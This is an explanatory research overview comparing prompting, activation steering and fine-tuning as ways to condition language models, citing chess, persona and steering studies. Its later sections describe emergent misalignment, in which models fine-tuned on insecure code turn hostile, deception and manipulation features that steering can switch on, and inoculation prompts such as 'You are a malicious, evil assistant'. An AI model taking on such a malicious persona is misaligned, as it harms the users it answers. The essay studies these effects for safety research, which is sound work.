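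An experiment to separate the three explanations would use a base model and an assistant made from it. Researchers would give both models several pages of real expert work on other problems in the same field, instead of a sentence about expertise. As a control, they would also give the base model pages of the same length and format by average authors. Finally, they would briefly retrain the assistant on a few expert answers and test it on different problems. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

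| Comparison | Ability is absent | Ability is already in use | Prompt isn't believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: expert pages or average pages | No difference | Expert pages help | Expert pages help |
| Assistant: expert pages or no pages | No difference | No difference | Expert pages help |
| Assistant: brief retraining or none | No difference | No difference | Retraining helps |

The pages and the retraining must not teach the model anything it needs for the test, or an ability it lacked before could be mistaken for a hidden one. The Codex experiment resembled the first row but used correct and buggy solutions instead of expert and average work. Codex had been trained only to predict text and code, and its output was better when the examples were better, as the last two explanations predict.

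Several results fit the explanation that assistants already use the ability they have without being asked. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the largest Llama and Gemma models tended to score lower when given personas with less education, but expert personas seldom raised their scores by much. Maia-2 at its highest ratings likewise had little to gain from retraining. But the persona studies gave assistants a single sentence, while the Codex study gave a different kind of model three complete solutions, so the difference in results could come from either the models or the prompts.

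A model may also discount a bare claim that the author is an expert, because the claim is weak evidence. Prompting with chess notation or correct code works, which suggests that a sample of good work is stronger evidence than a description of its author. Assistants do respond to the description by changing their tone and depth, but they may be treating it as an instruction about style. Similarly, models that could name the year given in their prompt still used verb tenses that fit a different year.

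Lack of ability best explains why models fail some hard problems, but a single wrong answer doesn't establish it. Yue and colleagues' base models solved many problems only after repeated tries, so it would be useful to measure how much a page of expert mathematics in the prompt raises the success rate on the first try. Code models can also assign a higher score to one answer but generate another. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) finds that they often generated known bugs more than the fixes, although the fixes consistently scored higher on one measure based on token probabilities.

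There is little direct evidence on whether base models respond better than assistants. A forum note, *rauno's shortform*, discusses chess tests by the blogger dynomight in which the gap between base and chat models was large in OpenAI's family but much smaller in others. The large gap may exist because training to follow instructions destroys chess ability, or because OpenAI's model was trained on more chess games. The tests also prompted base models with instructions, which rauno points out isn't the usual way to test them.

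For a superhuman author, the first row of the table requires pages that no person has written. In fields where AI systems have produced such work, a user could put it in the prompt, but the model would then be continuing an AI's text.

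## Can steering or fine-tuning impose conditions that prompts cannot?

A prompt affects a model's output only through what the model infers from the text. Someone with access to the model itself can also change its internal calculations while it runs (steering) or train it further (fine-tuning). Both can impose conditions that no opening text expresses, such as "a strong player takes over this badly played game" or "readers will find the finished text cheerful". But steering usually needs examples of the desired behavior, and fine-tuning needs examples or a way to score outputs, so neither is an easy way to get work that nobody has produced.

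### Making a steering vector

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The most common recipe for steering has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of texts, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations over each set and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, d, is the steering vector.
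4. While the model runs, add a multiple of the vector to the activations at that layer.

new activations = old activations + m × d

A positive m pushes the model toward the trait and a negative m pushes it away. The model itself can write the texts used to make the vector. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. It uses five instructions that induce a trait and five that suppress it, and asks 20 questions under each, for a total of 200 responses. A vector made this way is based on behavior that a prompt could already produce.

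### Overriding the evidence in a chess game

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models on 16 million human games written as lists of moves. The lists didn't include the players' ratings, but the models learned to estimate them. A simple classifier using the larger model's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method applied to a network with random weights reached 69.3%.

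Karvonen made a skill vector from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The models then played 5,000 games per setting against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, rated roughly 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. The table shows win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and start of game | No steering | Toward skill | Away from skill |
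|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Random moves are strong evidence of weak players, and the classifier labeled 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Karvonen suggests that the models therefore imitated weak players, as good predictors should, and that the vector restored much of their ability. A prompt can't easily do this, because the random moves have to stay in the game record and the models' input has no place for a rating.

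In normal games, steering helped much less. Karvonen notes that the average player in the training data was rated 1690, above the models' level, so the models may already have been playing about as well as they could. The larger model's gain of 2.7 percentage points is about three times its standard error, but Karvonen reports the best result from several steering settings, and selecting results this way tends to exaggerate small gains.

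It is unclear what a faithful output would be after the random moves. Strong players almost never begin a game that way, so the training data contain few examples of strong play after such an opening. Steering is most naturally read here as an intervention in which a strong player replaces the original one partway through. That may be what a user wants, but it differs from conditioning on one strong player having made all the moves.

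In another experiment, Karvonen edited the model's internal representation of the board to remove a piece the model was about to move. The edit subtracted the direction representing that piece on its square and left the list of moves unchanged. Afterward, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% before the edit.

This edit comes close to conditioning on a fact rather than an observation. The piece is still there according to the written record, but the model predicts as if it weren't. Wentworth thought that specifying an unusual world would require changing a model's internals, and this is a small example of doing so. Even though Karvonen could check every square against the rules of chess, the edit blurred the model's representation of other pawns. Nobody has a similar map of how a language model represents "alignment research succeeded".

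### Steering as a change in the prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect steering to conditioning through Bayes' theorem. In their account, a model gives some probability to each persona it might be writing as. Examples in the prompt are evidence about the persona, while steering changes the prior probability that the model starts from. With natural logarithms, their formula is

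log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any steering or examples, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants a and γ measure how strongly the model responds to steering and to examples, respectively, and α measures how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. If α were zero, every example would count equally, as it would for an ideal Bayesian with independent evidence.

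The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose a persona starts at a probability of one in a million, so b is about −13.8, and let γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, it takes about 191 examples in the prompt to reach even odds. Steering that multiplies the odds by 1,000 halves the gap in log-odds, which reduces the number of examples needed to about 48. Near even odds, a small change in steering or in the number of examples can change behavior suddenly.

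The researchers tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas that it rarely adopts, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. After seeing up to 128 example answers that fit the persona, the model answered yes or no to statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The researchers fitted the four constants to results at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behavior at others. The predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98 on average, and the predicted thresholds correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

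This is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add up in log odds, but weaker evidence that the model holds beliefs about personas, since other mechanisms could produce the same S-shaped curves. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that the model picks up quickly, and fitted averages over many questions. The formula did not hold at high steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

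If the formula holds, steering multiplies the odds of a persona by the same factor, e^(am), in every context. The KL-penalized target from reinforcement learning likewise multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor. But true conditioning also preserves the relative odds of different texts by the same persona, and a yes-or-no test can't show whether steering does that. Steering doesn't supply facts either. A page of a rare mathematician's work identifies the author and contains some of the mathematics, while a steering vector can only make the model draw on what it already knows.

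### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering affects individual inputs much less consistently than these averages suggest. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested two chat models on 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about personality and behavior. For several datasets, steering moved almost half the inputs away from the intended answer. Part of the variation depended on whether that answer was labeled A or B, or was yes or no, even though the researchers had balanced these labels when making the vectors.

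An effect that reverses between inputs can't be a constant shift in the odds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) offers a partial explanation based on 36 such datasets. Steering worked more reliably when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two sets of examples well. If a trait doesn't correspond to a single direction, the average activation difference may represent it poorly.

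Tan and colleagues also found that steering vectors tended to transfer less well between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently on them. The correlations were weak, but the finding is a concern for rare conditions, which usually require behavior that a model doesn't normally show.

### Steering against prompting

In 2025 a simple prompt usually beat steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had two Gemma models answer ordinary requests while bringing in one of 500 concepts. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any rating is low. Prompting averaged 0.894, the best steering method 0.543, and steering with the standard difference of averages 0.239.

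Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found one likely reason. They compared a model's activations with and without a prompt and found that the prompt changed them a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Standard steering adds the same amount at every token. Their method learns how much to add at each token by training the steered activations to match those a successful prompt produces. The table compares the methods on AxBench, using the concept sets taken from layer 20 of each model.

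| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Best steering method in the 2025 study | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Steering that imitates prompts, at all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Steering now leads on this test, though on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request. A stronger model also wrote the training responses for this benchmark, so the vectors may have been trained on better examples than the Gemma models' prompted answers.

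Prompts still did better on some formatting instructions. With Gemma-2-9B, prompting achieved 85.7% compliance, the best steering method 71.9%, and the two combined 93.1%. Because this kind of steering is derived from successful responses to a prompt, it can make a model meet a condition more reliably, but it first requires a prompt that sometimes works or good examples from elsewhere.

Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, each of which can serve as a steering direction. These directions performed poorly in the original AxBench study. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that they could come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, when labeled examples guided the choice of features, so this method also requires examples.

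### Pushing too hard

When m is increased to reach rarer conditions, the text usually becomes incoherent first. Izawa and colleagues steered two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, toward and away from six personas, including an evil one and a chronically helpless one. Coherence dropped sooner and more steeply when they steered toward an extreme persona than toward neutral behavior.

Even at steering strengths that made the models' writing incoherent, scores on MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except one that made up facts. Strong steering therefore doesn't always erase knowledge. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, steering that suppressed the content of an argument in favor of its logical form sharply reduced performance on factual tasks. Fluency held up at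 moderate strengths and declined only at high ones. The damage seems to depend on what the vector changes.

Larger models have the same difficulty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adding the same vector throughout made a 27-billion-parameter model less coherent as the strength increased. Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering only three attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, instead of a whole layer's combined activations. That allows somewhat stronger steering, but they tested it on personality and style. These experiments give no evidence that strengthening a "brilliant researcher" direction would produce brilliant research.

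### What a reward for cheerfulness implies

Fine-tuning can impose conditions on whole texts. Jermyn's examples are text that people would rate as positive, text that never involves violence, and text that contains a valid chess game. No prompt expresses these conditions exactly, because none of them fixes particular words. A developer can instead reward a model for meeting them, which works if the condition is easy to check and not too rare in the model's output before fine-tuning.

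Jermyn's main worry is that the reward doesn't determine why the condition holds. If a developer rewards cheerful text, the model might generalize as if people were kinder than its earlier training suggested, or as if the law restricted what people could publish. Stories of people helping each other should be more common in a kinder world, but might be less common in a censored one because people trust each other less.

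Training can favor the worse explanation. Suppose the model assigns a kind world twice the probability of a censored one, and 60% of texts are cheerful in the kind world and 90% in the censored one. After one cheerful text, the kind world is still slightly more likely. But if the model treats ten cheerful texts as coming from the same world, the censored world becomes about 29 times as likely as the kind one. People are rarely cheerful without exception, so censorship becomes a better explanation as a developer enforces the condition more consistently.

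Someone could test for this by measuring how the trained model writes about subjects that the reward didn't cover. A more ambitious condition, such as "experts rated this research highly", could be explained by good research, flattering prose or corrupt experts, and it would be harder to know which subjects to test.

### Insecure code and villains

Emergent misalignment is a real case of a model generalizing unexpectedly from its training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to answer coding requests with code that had security holes. The models then gave hostile and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests gave an educational reason for the insecure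 code.

The educational version is the most informative control because the code is still insecure, but a different kind of author would write it. A programmer who secretly gives a customer dangerous code probably means harm, while a teacher who provides a flawed example on request probably doesn't.

Even very weak evidence can add up over a training set. If a malicious persona starts with a probability of one in a million and an ideal Bayesian learns from 6,000 independent examples, each example need only be about 0.23% more likely under that persona to bring it to even odds. Fine-tuning can therefore make a rare persona common without a search, provided that someone already has the examples. It can also introduce a condition that nobody intended along with the intended one.

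Studies of the models' activations support the idea that a persona is involved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified features that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, made models more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to alignment.

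*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature in an otherwise aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned them almost to normal.

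A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features turned up recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the personas come from pretraining, as the simulator idea predicts. The evidence would be stronger if removing such stories from the pretraining data also weakened emergent misalignment. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes a somewhat different process, in which narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". Both processes may occur, since the villain features became stronger while the assistant features became weaker.

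### Telling the model why

Developers can use the same effect to control what a model learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training data, then remove it when they use the model. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model would carry both habits over to other requests. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other requests in English, often still in capitals.

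A model trained on an even mix of Spanish and French answers, with no added instruction, later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When an instruction about Spanish was added to the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Three sets of training data each made models more broadly misaligned: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and harmless but unusual tastes in art, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broader misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behavior.

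A Bayesian would expect this result. If the prompt already states that the author is malicious, insecure code provides little further evidence about the author, so it gives little reason to expect malice in other conversations. Consistent with this explanation, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code didn't.

In a more direct test, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish, so an instruction can rely on facts the model learned earlier. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than the explicit instruction to use capitals, which the Bayesian explanation doesn't predict.

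Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works because the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior during training. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about an author, and most of the results fit either explanation. The unwanted behavior also remains in the model, and other prompts can still bring it out. Some of these prompts don't ask for it directly, which the researchers describe as mysterious.

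### Persona selection

Anthropic's 2026 persona selection account fits these results into a general theory of AI assistants. According to the theory, a model learns during pretraining to write in the voices of many characters, and later training makes one of them, the assistant, much more likely. Each training example affects what kind of character the assistant is, so one can predict an example's effect by asking what kind of character would respond that way. This explains why the effect of training on insecure code depends on the reason for writing it.

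If this is right, fine-tuning conditions a model on an author, and people who choose training data should consider what the data imply about their author as well as what behavior they show. But the theory is easier to use for explaining results than for predicting them. Few people would have guessed that a taste for bad recorder music suggests a malicious author. Measuring persona features could make the theory easier to test, since in the OpenAI study the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before it appeared in the model's answers.

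Critics also doubt that the theory will help much with future systems. Hubinger expects it to become less accurate as reinforcement learning increases, and *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is pessimistic about relying on it for superintelligent AI. Pretraining data include many descriptions of superintelligent characters but no text by a real one, so a model asked to be a good superintelligence would have to work from fiction and speculation.

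### Is a fine-tuned model still a conditioned predictor?

In a trivial sense, the answer is always yes. Let π(x) be the base model's probability for a text and q(x) the fine-tuned model's. One can always write

q(x) = π(x) × w(x), where w(x) = q(x)/π(x)

as long as the base model gives every text at least some probability. The weight w(x) then plays the role of evidence, and the fine-tuned model is the base model after an update on that evidence. But this would be true even of a model trained to write gibberish or to pursue a goal. Calling a fine-tuned model a conditioned predictor is informative only if the weights correspond to a condition that someone could state without simply listing the model's outputs.

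Conditioning on a yes-or-no property should multiply the probability of every text that passes by the same factor. Suppose a base model is four times as likely to produce one correct proof as another, and the fine-tuned model is 99 times as likely. The extra factor of about 25 must come from something other than correctness, such as a preference for a certain style. Researchers can measure this factor whenever they have both models, although a more complicated condition could still explain it.

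Hubinger and colleagues suggested looking for a prompt that makes the base model behave like the fine-tuned model. Finding one would show that the behavior was already available under some condition. A failed search proves less, because a suitable prompt may just be hard to find. They also suggested testing how easily further training can recover abilities that fine-tuning seems to have removed.

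The evidence so far differs by the kind of training. The villain features and the easy reversal of misalignment suggest that light fine-tuning often acts on personas the base model already had. Yue and colleagues' results partly fit this, since reinforcement learning mostly made existing answers easier to draw, but it didn't preserve their original odds. Kaplan's account of what current models learn at that stage suggests that heavy training does much more than select an author.

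If a fine-tuned model is no longer a conditioned predictor, the original argument for safety doesn't apply to it. Dating a prompt to before the first dangerous AI, or signing it with a human name, helps only if the model writes what the implied author would have written. A model with its own goals could interpret the prompt correctly and still write something else.

Developers could return to the base model and use only prompts and moderate steering, which would keep the proposal's first premise more plausible. But they would lose any abilities that later training added. For current models, those may include much of the skill in science and programming that made the proposal attractive.
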